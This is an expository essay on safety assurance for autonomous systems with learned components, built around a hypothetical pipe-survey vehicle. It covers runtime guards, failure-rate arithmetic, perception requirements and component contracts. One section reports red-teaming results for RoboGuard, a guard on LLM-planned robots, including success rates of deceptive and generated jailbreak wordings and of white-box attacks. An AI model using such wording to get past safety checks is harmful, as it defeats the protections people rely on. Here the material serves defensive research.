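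This design goes back to the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) proposed Simplex for a different problem. Factories and defence organisations were keeping outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt their operations. In one of the paper's anecdotes, researchers found a way to improve a plant's yield, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had shut the process down.

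Engineers usually protected a system by running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote. If they upgraded a minority of the computers, the old versions outvoted the new one, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version could determine the result. Simplex instead allows two controllers to behave differently, provided both meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues divide the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states, in which damage or injury occurs, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. For the pipe vehicle, the mishap is hitting an obstacle and the safety margin is 2 metres.

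Teaching slides based on *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, by Sha of the University of Illinois, reduce the pattern to three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well, a simple one that is highly reliable, and logic that checks safety and switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) writes in a doctoral dissertation that the system keeps the safety of the simple subsystem and gains the features of the complex one. The pattern suits neural networks because it does not require anyone to know what is wrong with the complex subsystem. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the industry guideline ASTM F3269-17 endorses guards of this kind for unmanned aircraft.

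### A guard for the 2-metre rule

The guard in the pipe vehicle's plan stops the vehicle if a raw sonar echo comes from less than 5 metres ahead. At top speed, the vehicle travels 0.5 metres in the half second allowed for the guard to respond and another 2 metres while braking, and the echo may be wrong by 0.1 metres. The vehicle therefore stops at least 5.0 − 0.5 − 2.0 − 0.1 = 2.4 metres from the obstacle. This holds even if the network has labelled a rock as seabed and the planner has routed the vehicle through it.

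Unfortunately, the fixed distance also causes needless stops. Suppose the network correctly reports a rock at 8 metres. Two seconds later, at 6 metres, the vehicle starts braking, and it would come to rest 4 metres from the rock. On the way it comes within 5 metres, so the guard intervenes although nothing has gone wrong. The company can avoid this by making the trigger distance d depend on the vehicle's speed v:

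d = 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.5v + v² / (2 × 0.25) = 2.1 + 0.5v + 2v²

The guard now intervenes at 4.6 metres if the vehicle is moving at 1 metre per second and at 2.85 metres if it is moving at 0.5 metres per second. The braking vehicle has slowed to about 0.7 metres per second by the time it is 5 metres from the rock. At that speed the trigger distance is 3.5 metres, so the guard does not intervene. A real guard would also need an allowance for errors in the speed reading.

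The 2-metre rule applies in every direction, but the guard covers only the area ahead. The company could add echo sounders on both sides and test how quickly the vehicle can stop drifting sideways. Covering the area below is harder because the guard cannot use raw echoes to tell a rock lying beside the pipe from the pipe itself or the seabed beneath it. The pipe and that seabed do not count as obstacles, so the guard must ignore echoes from below, and the vehicle still depends on the network to avoid those rocks.

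With the sounders fitted, the plan changes as follows.

| Part of the vehicle | Change to the plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network, world model and planner | Criticality falls from level 3 to level 2, except for obstacles below the vehicle | Elsewhere, an error usually stops the survey instead of causing a collision |
| Controller | Its braking function rises from level 2 to level 4 | The guard cannot stop the vehicle if the brakes fail |
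| Sonar | A new entry requires tests of how often an obstacle returns no usable echo | The guard depends on raw echoes |
| Runtime guard | Theorem proving for the distance formula joins the existing checks | Speed and distance vary continuously |

### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose a cognitive component proposes an unsafe action in 1 of every 100 missions, and the guard misses 1 in 1,000 of those actions. The probability that an unsafe action goes ahead on a given mission is

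P(unsafe action) × P(guard misses it, given that it is unsafe) = 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000.

Showing directly, at 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails in no more than 1 in 100,000 missions would take about 300,000 missions without a failure. Testing the component and the guard separately seems to need far fewer trials: 299 missions in which the component proposes nothing unsafe, and 2,995 unsafe actions that the guard blocks. Each result has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined failure rate is at least 90 per cent.

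The reduction in testing depends on where the 2,995 unsafe actions come from. The guard's probability is conditional on the component producing an unsafe action, so it has to apply to the unsafe actions that the component actually produces. If those occur once in 100 missions, collecting 2,995 of them takes about 299,500 missions, and there is no reduction.

The company might instead switch the network off and stage 2,995 encounters with rocks. But suppose that 1 in 10 of the network's real misses involves a loose fishing net, and that half the nets return an echo too faint for the guard to detect. The guard's true miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509, or about 1 in 20. Unsafe actions go ahead in about 1 mission in 2,000, 50 times the calculated rate, and no number of tests with rocks would reveal the error.

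Proof removes part of this difficulty. If a model checker has shown that the guard responds correctly to every combination of echo, speed and battery level, the remaining doubts are physical ones, about whether the obstacle returns an echo and whether the brakes work. The company should also save the raw sonar data from every obstacle the network misses in testing and run it through the guard. It can learn more about the guard from the six rocks the network missed on gravel in the sea trials than from hundreds of rocks the network found. It should repeat this test whenever it retrains the network.

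The other factor, how often the guard has to intervene, needs monitoring in service. If the guard used to intervene in 1 mission out of 100 and now intervenes in 1 out of 20, the rate of unsafe actions has probably risen to 1 in 20,000, even though no accident has happened. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking such warning signs, known as safety performance indicators. Another example would be a car repeatedly coming within a metre of pedestrians.

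### Why independence cannot be assumed

If the guard's failures were independent of the network's, any fair sample of obstacles would give the right miss rate. The best-known evidence against taking this independence for granted is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

The researchers asked students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student, before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a heavily tested reference program.

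All 27 programs were right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent, and six never failed. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Even if each program had failed on 1 input in 100, the chance of eight independent failures coinciding anywhere in a million tests would have been less than 1 in 5,000. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that their results rule out, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the model in which the programs failed independently.

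The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had not copied each other, but they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. This suggests that their programs failed together because some cases were hard for everyone. A guard differs from a neural network much more than one student's program differs from another's, so the experiment does not show that a guard and a network will fail together. But they work in the same sea, where a faint echo is hard for both, so they might still fail on some of the same cases.

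Bloomfield and Rushby cite an incident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included this, and several perception systems could all have failed on it. They accept that engineers can establish modest confidence that such systems fail independently, but see no feasible way to establish the very high confidence needed to multiply two small failure rates.

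The question is topical again because language models, AI systems trained to produce text, can write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with writing many versions of a program to one specification. Models trained on similar text may well make mistakes on the same hard cases, as the students did.

### When a guard justifies weaker evidence

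The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about a system that has a validated guard, which its guidebook calls a runtime assurance manager, but this can be justified only one hazard at a time. The guard must be able to detect the hazard without relying on the component it guards, and to act while a safe fallback is still available. The component must not be able to override the guard or switch it off.

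On the pipe vehicle, these conditions hold for a rock ahead that returns a clear echo, so the company can accept weaker evidence that the network will find such rocks. They do not hold for a rock beside the pipe or a net with a faint echo. If a licence relaxed the network's requirement for every hazard because the vehicle has a guard, there would be no good evidence that the network finds those two hazards, and the guard would not protect against them.

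The company still needs to know roughly how often the network fails, unless the guard almost never fails. If the network proposed an unsafe action on every mission, a guard that missed 1 in 1,000 would allow an unsafe action once in 1,000 missions on average.

Some of the verification work also shifts to the guard. The Department warns that a guard needs verification and validation of its own, adds complexity and takes computing power. It describes the guard as a deterministic "wrapper" but says that machine learning may help to detect anomalies. A guard that relied on a learned detector would raise the same doubts as the component it guards, so it would not justify requiring less evidence for that component. But a sound guard can make testing more productive, because testers can try riskier manoeuvres without losing the vehicle.

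### Guards that share the component's perception

The most serious objection to the dependability view is that a guard can check an action only against some representation of the world, which often comes from a neural network. If the network has missed a pedestrian, a guard using the same representation will allow a route that would hit the pedestrian.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path because it kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown. A runtime guard that relied on the same tracking would have had no reliable prediction of her path to check, even if the guard itself had been perfectly verified.

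Bloomfield and Rushby accept the objection and compare several arrangements. The table gives four of them, with an equivalent for the pipe vehicle.

| Arrangement | Assurance it can provide | Example on the pipe vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A guard checks actions against the component's own world model | None that engineers can rely on | A second clearance check on the planner's map |
| Several different perception systems build one world model, and a guard checks actions against it | Weak | Two networks trained on different pictures |
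| A conventional guard uses its own simple sensing | Strong, but its interventions may be crude | The raw-echo guard |
| The previous two arrangements together | Strong, with fewer crude interventions | Two networks and the raw-echo guard |

The last arrangement is an example of defence in depth, in which several layers of protection back each other up. Nuclear power stations use three layers: an operational control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that stops it if the first two fail. Engineers base their assurance on the shutdown system. They do not need to prove that the limitation system is independent of the others, because its role is to make expensive shutdowns rare.

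A car could work the same way. Suppose its main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own AI perception could change lanes earlier, in case the main system is wrong. If that layer failed, the emergency guard would still brake.

Designers can sometimes avoid the perception problem altogether. An aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a given block of airspace can check its position with conventional navigation alone. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track does not have to recognise cyclists. Both designs give up some usefulness in exchange for a guard that engineers can verify.

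### Boundaries, missions and stopping

Safe boundaries are also hard to define in traffic, though a limit such as two metres from a rock is easy to state and measure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, but emergency braking deals mainly with collisions straight ahead. In American Automobile Association tests, automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. Cars can also cause harm without hitting anything. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews.

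Defenders of simple guards can reply that the number of possible accidents matters less than the number of possible responses. In the last second, a car can do little except brake or swerve. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest fitting several guards, each for a narrow set of operating conditions. For example, one guard could use radar and emergency braking in heavy traffic, and another could use longer-range sensing and speed control on motorways. The part that selects the guard must then be as well assured as the guards.

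Even a perfect guard ensures only safety. A pipe vehicle that stopped at every shoal of fish would never hit a mooring, but it wouldn't finish a survey either. The guard also doesn't ensure that the pictures show the cracks, so the pipe's owner needs as much evidence about the cameras and the network as they would without the guard. A guard that is too strict can make the other components perform worse, because a planner has to avoid good, safe routes that would trigger it.

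Finally, some systems have no safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed, which worked because trains can stop and wait. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. The aircraft still had to fly and land, so this was acceptable only because the crew had backup procedures. An aircraft without a crew needs a fallback that can find a landing place, and that fallback may need much of the perception that the designers were trying not to rely on.

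The pipe vehicle is between these two cases. It can hold its position for a while, but this uses its battery, so stopping cannot be the last step. The plan left open what the guard should do about a rock ahead when the battery is 5 points below reserve. The guard could therefore stop the vehicle and then bring it straight up, provided that an upward-facing echo sounder finds nothing above it. The operator would still have to decide whether surfacing there is safe for passing boats.

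### Checking plans written by language models

Some robots now plan with a language model, which turns an instruction in ordinary English into a series of actions. Nobody can verify in advance every plan the model might write, so researchers have begun to check each plan before the robot carries it out.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard called RoboGuard. A designer gives it general rules, such as not harming anyone and keeping out of hazardous areas. A second language model, which is not given the user's instructions, uses the robot's current map to turn these rules into temporal-logic requirements for that place. A conventional program then checks the proposed plan against the requirements step by step and, if the plan fails, replaces it with one that meets them.

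The researchers used GPT-4o, now an old model, both to plan and to write the requirements. They tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each in ten wordings and three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per type of request. Some requests were direct, and others were worded to get past the planner's own safeguards. They also gave the robot ten safe tasks.

| Request | Succeeded without the guard | Succeeded with the guard |
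|---|---|---|
| Safe task | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, asked directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, in a standard deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful, in wording generated to deceive the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |

This is a large improvement, and the guard did not stop the robot from doing useful work. By the conditional calculation, however, the guard missed about 1 in 90 of the unsafe plans that the template produced and 1 in 40 of those from the generated wording, both far higher than 1 in 1,000. When attackers could see the guard's internal workings, 5.2 per cent of their attempts succeeded. These rates come from deliberate attacks and may not apply to a planner's ordinary mistakes.

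On a real wheeled robot, the guard stopped all 35 harmful requests that had succeeded without it. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent, and the requests covered only seven behaviours, each worded five ways.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that their program always returns a plan that meets the requirements. The proof does not cover the requirements, because a language model writes them. Some failures occurred when the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the requirements, and 12.8 per cent of the time when it did not. The guard also needs an accurate map. It therefore combines a verified check with unverified perception and rules, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's standards it is a useful middle layer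 but not the final one.

Other designs differ in who writes the requirements and what happens after a failed check. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses a logic that scores each plan by the margin by which it meets or misses a requirement. If the pipe vehicle's 2-metre rule were scored this way, a route that passed 2.4 metres from a rock would get +0.4 and one that passed at 1.7 metres would get −0.3. A plan with a negative score goes back to the language model for another attempt. In *As You Wish* (2026), on farm robots, one language model writes the temporal-logic requirements and a separate one does the verification in place of a person. Using separate models is sensible, but it does not make their mistakes independent.

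If the pipe-survey company replaced its path planner with a language model, the raw-echo guard would work unchanged, because it does not depend on how the vehicle chose its route. The proof of the guard's logic would still hold, but the company would have to measure again how often the guard intervenes and which unsafe actions it misses.

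## Whether requirements for cognitive components can be verified

Every method in the pipe vehicle's plan checks a component against its requirement, so a successful check is only as useful as the requirement. Engineers can state exactly what the runtime guard and the decision agent must do, but they disagree about whether they can do so for perception. Some also doubt that requirements on behaviour are enough for a component that makes decisions.

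### What logic can state

The decision agent must choose to surface whenever the battery is at or below reserve. In temporal logic, this becomes

always (battery ≤ reserve → next goal = surface)

Every term stands for a number or a named option, so a model checker can work out whether each state satisfies the formula.

Under a similar requirement to recognise the pipe, the network must correctly label the pipe in every sonar picture that shows it, but nobody can define in logic which pictures those are. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for using simulators to help specify perception, points out that any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few such grids make sense and no one can describe which ones do. To state that a network has found every pedestrian, engineers also need to know where the pedestrians are, and they have no formal way to get this from the pixels.

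The developers could describe the pipe as a long bright strip with a shadow beside it. They would then need exceptions for a pipe that is half buried or covered in weed, and another rule to exclude a straight ridge of gravel. If they completed the description, they could probably use it instead of the network.

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) calls "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. People also apply such concepts inconsistently. In an experiment the paper cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81 per cent of their own earlier labels.

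### Substitutes for a complete specification

Developers can instead require a certain accuracy on a set of labelled pictures. This is easy to measure, but it may be a poor measure of safety. Suppose the sonar first shows a rock at 15 metres and takes a picture every two seconds while the vehicle moves at 1 metre per second. The network has four chances to report the rock before the 8-metre limit, at 15, 13, 11 and 9 metres. If it finds rocks in 80 per cent of pictures and its misses are independent, it misses all four times in 1.6 of every 1,000 encounters (0.2⁴). If it always misses the same rocks, its accuracy is still 80 per cent, but it fails in 200 of every 1,000 encounters. The plan avoids this problem by counting encounters instead of pictures.

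Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. The pipe vehicle could fail to detect 50 rocks far off to one side without harm, but hit the only mooring in the area because it failed to detect it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins therefore warn that high recall (the share of real objects that a network detects) does not directly translate into safe operation.

Setting an accuracy target means accepting some errors in advance, which conflicts with the traditional view of software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that under ISO 26262 every failed software test is serious, because programmers can eliminate any error on an input they know about. The standard allows hardware a very low failure rate because nobody can eliminate random faults. A trained network typically fails some of its tests, so in this respect it is more like hardware.

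Verifiers can instead prove robustness near known examples. According to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), researchers have largely concentrated on robustness and on limits to a network's outputs because neither requires them to describe a set of relevant images. But a proof about small changes to a picture of one rock does not cover a different rock. Robustness also has no agreed formal definition, and a network that tolerates sensor noise may still fail in rain.

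Rules about physical plausibility can be applied to more pictures. For example, the region labelled as pipe should form an unbroken strip of about the right width and not jump 5 metres sideways between pictures. Engineers can write such rules in logic and check them while the vehicle is working. However, a network that labels a gravel ridge as pipe may satisfy all the rules, and a network that never labels anything as pipe will satisfy them too.

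*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* recommends writing the strongest partial specification possible and compensating for the gaps with complete requirements on the dataset. Developers should also check why the network passed each test. For example, average image brightness might correlate strongly with the presence of a pedestrian in a given dataset, but a detector that relied on brightness would pass for the wrong reason.

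A specification can also come from a simulator or a second network. *CAMUS* uses the simulator's settings. If the simulator has placed a pedestrian in the scene, the network must find one. This formally defines a simulated pedestrian, but not a real one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests training a second network to recognise, say, stop signs, and then proving that the first network behaves correctly whenever the second detects one. The second network needs different training data to avoid systematic errors. Even then, the proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both could miss the same faded sign.

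### Working backwards from the system's safety need

Developers can derive the most useful limits on perception from what the whole system needs. Suppose the pipe-survey company fits a heavier camera, which increases the vehicle's braking distance from 2 metres to 3. The vehicle moves at 1 metre per second and must keep 2 metres clear, so it has to detect an obstacle at

2 + 3 = 5 metres

or more, plus 1 metre for each second of processing delay. With the planned two-second delay and the 1-metre allowance for map and steering errors, this makes 8 metres. The network's existing requirement is just sufficient, but the company has used up all its slack.

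A requirement of this kind has a clear reason, and the company can recalculate it when the design changes, but it does not define what counts as an obstacle. For example, a drifting clump of weed may be wider than 0.3 metres, and the operator has to decide whether the vehicle must avoid it.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, gave a much fuller derivation for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. The car travels at 31 metres per second, and its probability of leaving the safe area must be below 1 in 100 million per hour. They concluded that the error in its estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive camera frames, about 1.4 seconds. From this they derived minimum requirements for the network that detects lane markings. It must find more than 91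 per cent of real markings, and more than 99.5 per cent of the markings it reports must be real.

The derivation is least convincing for the network's overall accuracy. A model of how errors persist from frame to frame gave a minimum of 0.973, but Shahbeigi and colleagues settled on 0.889 after considering other safeguards in the design and the results of offline validation. The lower figure allows about four times as many wrong frames. They leave the full derivations to later work, so an outside assessor could not yet check whether the safeguards justify the difference. They also acknowledge that probabilities do not cover systematic failures. If the network always fails on a certain kind of road surface, the error will last as long as the surface does, so the developers have to find and remove such failures before the car enters service.

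*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) expresses limits on perception as a perception contract, which assigns a set of permitted readings to each true state of the system. If a rock is 10 metres away, for example, the contract might permit any reading from 9.4 to 10.6 metres. The real perception component's readings must stay within the permitted set, and the system must remain safe whichever permitted reading it receives. Engineers can prove the second requirement mathematically. The first has to hold in only part of the environment, and for the pipe vehicle the company would have to support it with sea trials.

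*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that a learned component may not need a formal specification. It proposes that engineers precisely specify the behaviour of the entire system, or at least of a subsystem, and accept an approximate specification for the component. This is a good way to define failure, because testers of an autonomous ship, for example, need only know where the rocks are to tell whether it is steering into danger. But the developers still need a target for the component itself, since they cannot run a sea trial after every change.

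### Different meanings of the same requirement

Leahy and colleagues argue that even good requirements for each component may not fit together. Their example is the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To verify it, engineers must reason about how the system perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, decides what to do and carries out the decision. These steps have different semantics, meaning that the terms in their requirements refer to different kinds of things. Engineers may be able to verify each step, but moving from one to another is "non-trivial".

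In the pipe vehicle, the network represents an obstacle as a labelled region of a picture, the agent represents it as a true-or-false belief, and the controller represents it as a distance in metres. Something has to convert the labels into a belief. Suppose the developers reduce false alarms by making the world model wait for obstacle labels in two successive pictures. This adds 2 seconds, so the vehicle travels another 2 metres before it reacts. The network still labels rocks correctly and the agent still responds correctly to its beliefs, but the vehicle may stop too close to the rock.

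Leahy and colleagues present a consensus among specialists rather than experimental results, and they call for research on how to check that such translations are correct and complete. Ordinary arithmetic is often enough for distances and delays, but it helps much less with a requirement to behave "reasonably" near people, which Leahy and colleagues consider very difficult to express for a machine.

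### Sifakis on cognitive properties

Another objection is that behavioural requirements leave out part of what makes a decision-maker trustworthy. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, divides an agent's properties into behavioural and cognitive ones. Behavioural properties, such as safety, security and usefulness, concern the agent's inputs and outputs. Cognitive properties concern how it uses its knowledge to make decisions. Some of these are normative, such as not knowingly breaking a rule, and others concern how well the agent chooses and plans its goals.

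As with the two speeding cars, behaviour alone may not show why an agent acted. If it asserts that the Earth is flat, it may be lying or merely misinformed. Sifakis writes the condition for dishonesty as

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

which means that agent x asserts p while knowing that p is false. Similarly, an agent acts irresponsibly if it performs an action a that it knows its norms N prohibit:

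does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

An agent is not responsible for breaking a prohibition it does not know about. For example, the gauge error caused the pipe vehicle's agent to break the battery requirement, but the action was allowed according to the agent's stored information.

To evaluate these formulas, engineers need access to what the agent knows. Sifakis therefore proposes an architecture built around an explicit knowledge base of goals, norms and values. The pipe vehicle's rule-based agent already provides some of this access. A model checker can search its 24 states for one where the agent has stored the belief that the battery is at or below reserve and still chooses another goal. Engineers can therefore test a simple normative property for a small agent of this kind.

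A neural network cannot be verified by inspecting its beliefs, because it has no list of them. Sifakis considers validating cognitive properties extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current techniques. He also argues that responsibility requires an agent to act intentionally and bear the consequences of its actions, which a machine cannot do in the way a person can. For example, a penalty is only a negative score to a machine. If he is right about this, no test result could show that a machine is responsible in the full sense.

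Some cognitive properties, such as rationality, are easier to test than others. According to Sifakis, a rational agent finds similar solutions in logically equivalent situations, and if it passes a difficult test, it also passes easier ones. Testers can check this with pairs of scenarios. For example, if a vehicle passes safely through a field of three rocks, they can remove one rock and run the scenario again. Sifakis cites simulation experiments in which AI driving agents handled a hard situation but failed an easier version of it, and concludes that these agents are not rational. His evidence comes entirely from behaviour, which is in some tension with his claim that observed behaviour cannot determine cognitive properties. Such tests can show that an agent is not rational, but passing them does not prove that it is.

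Given this finding, the pipe-survey company cannot infer that a network that finds small rocks on gravel will also find large rocks on sand. This matters in practice because testers often concentrate on the hardest cases and assume that the network will handle the rest.

A regulator could reasonably license a vehicle on its behaviour alone if the tests cover every situation that matters. In situations the tests don't cover, knowing the reasons for the vehicle's decisions helps to predict what it will do, which is the best argument for examining them. These reasons matter more for a car that may have to break a traffic rule in an emergency than for a pipe vehicle choosing among three goals.

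### York's guidance on component requirements

The University of York's online guidance shows how far practice is behind these proposals. In June 2024, the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy had no practical guidance on showing that component requirements are sufficient, and it had still not added any by August 2026. The Centre's entry one level up, *2.2.1.6 Validation of requirements for SUDA elements*, had the same gap.

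*1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, gives advice about the whole system. It recommends involving a range of stakeholders, who may disagree about what is safe enough, and using simulation to show them the specified behaviour. By November 2025, the Centre also had guidance on verifying requirements for sensing, understanding and deciding. A developer could therefore get help checking whether a perception component meets its requirement, but not whether that requirement is good enough.

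The web page may be empty only because no one has returned to it, so it is weak evidence that the problem is insoluble. York's own researchers carried out the lane-keeping study in the meantime. But Shahbeigi and Hawkins also find that York's two main assurance methods lack detailed guidance on defining and assessing safety requirements for machine learning, so the gap extends beyond that page.

### Refining requirements through testing and operation

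Many engineers would reply that requirements do not have to be perfect at the start, because developers can improve them whenever the system fails. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, turn this into a systematic process. They begin with a standard relation from requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

This means that if the assumptions D about the surroundings hold, a system built to specification S satisfies the requirements R. When the system fails a test within the intended operating conditions, the developers decide whether to change D, S or R.

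The researchers tried the process on a simulated car that had to brake for pedestrians. The first version consistently failed to detect children well enough to brake. Training the network on 1,000 more examples of child pedestrians cut the collision rate in the scenarios that had failed from 100 per cent to zero in normal weather. Using only 50 examples of failures made little difference. In another variant, the car braked gently when the network was 30 per cent confident and fully above 85 per cent. This reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs without retraining, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 23 per cent.

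A larger network was more accurate but still failed at short distances, which Bennaceur and colleagues attribute to its slower processing. This explanation is doubtful because the extra delay was only 1.6 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 2 centimetres in that time.

The experiment shows that failures can reveal a missing requirement. Nobody needed a definition of "pedestrian" to see that the requirement had to cover children. But the process finds only failures in situations that the developers think to generate, and Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that it may never settle on a final set of requirements. It also lets developers avoid fixing a failure by narrowing the operating conditions. If the pipe vehicle misses rocks in cloudy water, the company could exclude cloudy water and declare the requirement met, which is legitimate only if the vehicle stays out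 of such water.

Companies can also struggle to keep their requirements up to date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on or study vehicle perception. They found that software updates could outpace verification and that written requirements could stop matching the retrained system's behavior. The interviews do not show how often this leads to failures, but they suggest that refinement needs a strict rule for repeating the checks.

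Learning from operation is also limited because, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out, a system in operation has no ground truth, meaning no independent record of what is really there. If the pipe vehicle fails to detect a rock but happens to pass it safely, nobody may ever learn of the error. The runtime guard helps with rocks directly ahead, because it can record a raw echo from something the network did not report.

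### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The best evidence would come from comparing failures in service with the requirements developers had verified. For each failure, investigators would need the original assurance plan and recordings from inside the system.

| What the investigators find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A component broke a requirement that the company had verified | The verification was too weak |
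| Every component met its requirement and every assumption held | A requirement was wrong or missing |
| The surroundings broke an assumption | The company set the operating conditions badly or did not monitor them |
| Nobody can tell whether the component met its requirement | The requirement was too vague to verify |

The sceptics would have a strong case if wrong, missing or vague requirements caused most perception failures but few failures of controllers and decision agents. Better testing would be the priority if most perception failures violated clear requirements. To show whether better requirements make failures rarer, the study would have to cover several companies and include systems that did not fail.

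Researchers could test individual derivations sooner. For the lane-keeping car, they could run two networks, with accuracies of 0.889 and 0.973, in the same simulated vehicle and compare how often it left its lane with each.

Accidents may be too rare to give investigators enough cases to classify, but interventions by a guard are more common. If the pipe vehicle's guard intervenes once every 100 missions, 10,000 missions would provide about 100 cases, possibly without any collisions.

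## Whether evidence about components supports claims about the system

Suppose the pipe-survey company has stated a good requirement for every component and verified that each component meets its requirement. The harbour authority still wants to know whether the assembled vehicle will stay clear of moorings. Some engineers would infer this from the evidence about the components. Others think that safety is a property of the whole system and that no amount of evidence about its parts can establish it.

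### The case for composition

Each row of the company's plan is a component contract, and contracts fit together when one component's guarantee supplies another's assumption. If every component meets its contract whenever its assumptions hold, and the contracts jointly imply the system requirement, then the system meets that requirement. For the 2-metre rule, the argument has four steps:

1. The network reports every obstacle at least 0.3 metres wide before it comes within 8 metres.
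2. Given that report, the world model places the obstacle within 0.6 metres of its true position.
3. Given a map that accurate, the planner keeps the route 3.0 metres from the mapped obstacle.
4. Given that route, the controller keeps the vehicle within 0.4 metres of it.

The vehicle therefore stays at least 3.0 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.0 metres from the real obstacle.

Checking components separately is attractive mainly because it takes less work. If each of the four components had 100 cases worth checking, the company would need 400 runs, whereas checking every combination would take 100 million. The company can also replace the planner and verify only the new one, as long as the contract stays the same.

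Some assumptions, such as that the sonar works and that the current is below 0.5 metres per second, don't come from any component. They become assumptions about the whole vehicle, and the company has to include them in its operating conditions.

The components also form a loop, because the controller moves the sonar, which changes what the network receives next. Engineers handle this by reasoning one moment at a time. If every contract has held so far, each component's assumptions hold now, so its guarantee holds at the next moment too.

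### Adding up the failures

No real network meets its contract every time, so the company needs a version of the argument with probabilities. Suppose the vehicle meets ten obstacles on each mission and the network misses 1 in 1,000. The network then breaks its contract on at most 0.01 of missions. Suppose also that the world model and the controller each break theirs on 0.001 of missions, and that the planner's proof rules out a failure there. If the contracts jointly imply the 2-metre rule, the vehicle can break the rule only on a mission where some component has broken its contract:

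P(vehicle fails) ≤ 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.012

Adding the components' failure rates gives an upper limit on the share of missions they spoil, even if their failures are not independent. Suppose that out of 1,000 missions, the network spoils 10 on average, the world model 1 and the controller 1. Together they spoil 12 if these are all different missions, and fewer if some overlap. The combined failure rate would be 0.01198 if the failures were independent and 0.010 if they overlapped completely, so independence makes little difference here. It matters far more for a guard, because the company multiplies the network's failure rate by the guard's and needs the guard's rate on the cases the network gets wrong.

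The bound depends on the contracts being complete, but those in the four-step argument above have a gap. The planner must send a failure signal when no safe route exists, but no contract requires any component to act on it. The controller could therefore continue along the old route towards a newly discovered rock even though every component had met its contract.

The assumptions also have to hold in use. If the current exceeds 0.5 metres per second on 1 mission in 50, the guarantee in the controller's contract does not apply to those missions, and the bound rises from 0.012 to 0.032.

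Finally, all the figures must apply to the same missions. The network's 0.01 is for missions with ten obstacles. In a crowded harbour with 60 obstacles per mission, its share rises to 0.06 and the total to 0.062, even though the network is just as reliable on each obstacle.

### An air taxi with a software copilot

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, tried composition on a small urban passenger aircraft with a software agent as copilot. In one scenario, tall buildings make GPS unreliable. The agent detects that GPS does not match two other position sensors and warns the pilot, who decides whether to stop using GPS.

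The researchers described the aircraft, the agent and the pilot in an architecture model and gave each a contract. They then used a tool called AGREE to prove that the contracts together imply nine properties of the team. One was that the aircraft keeps using its current sensor if the pilot disagrees that the sensor is unreliable.

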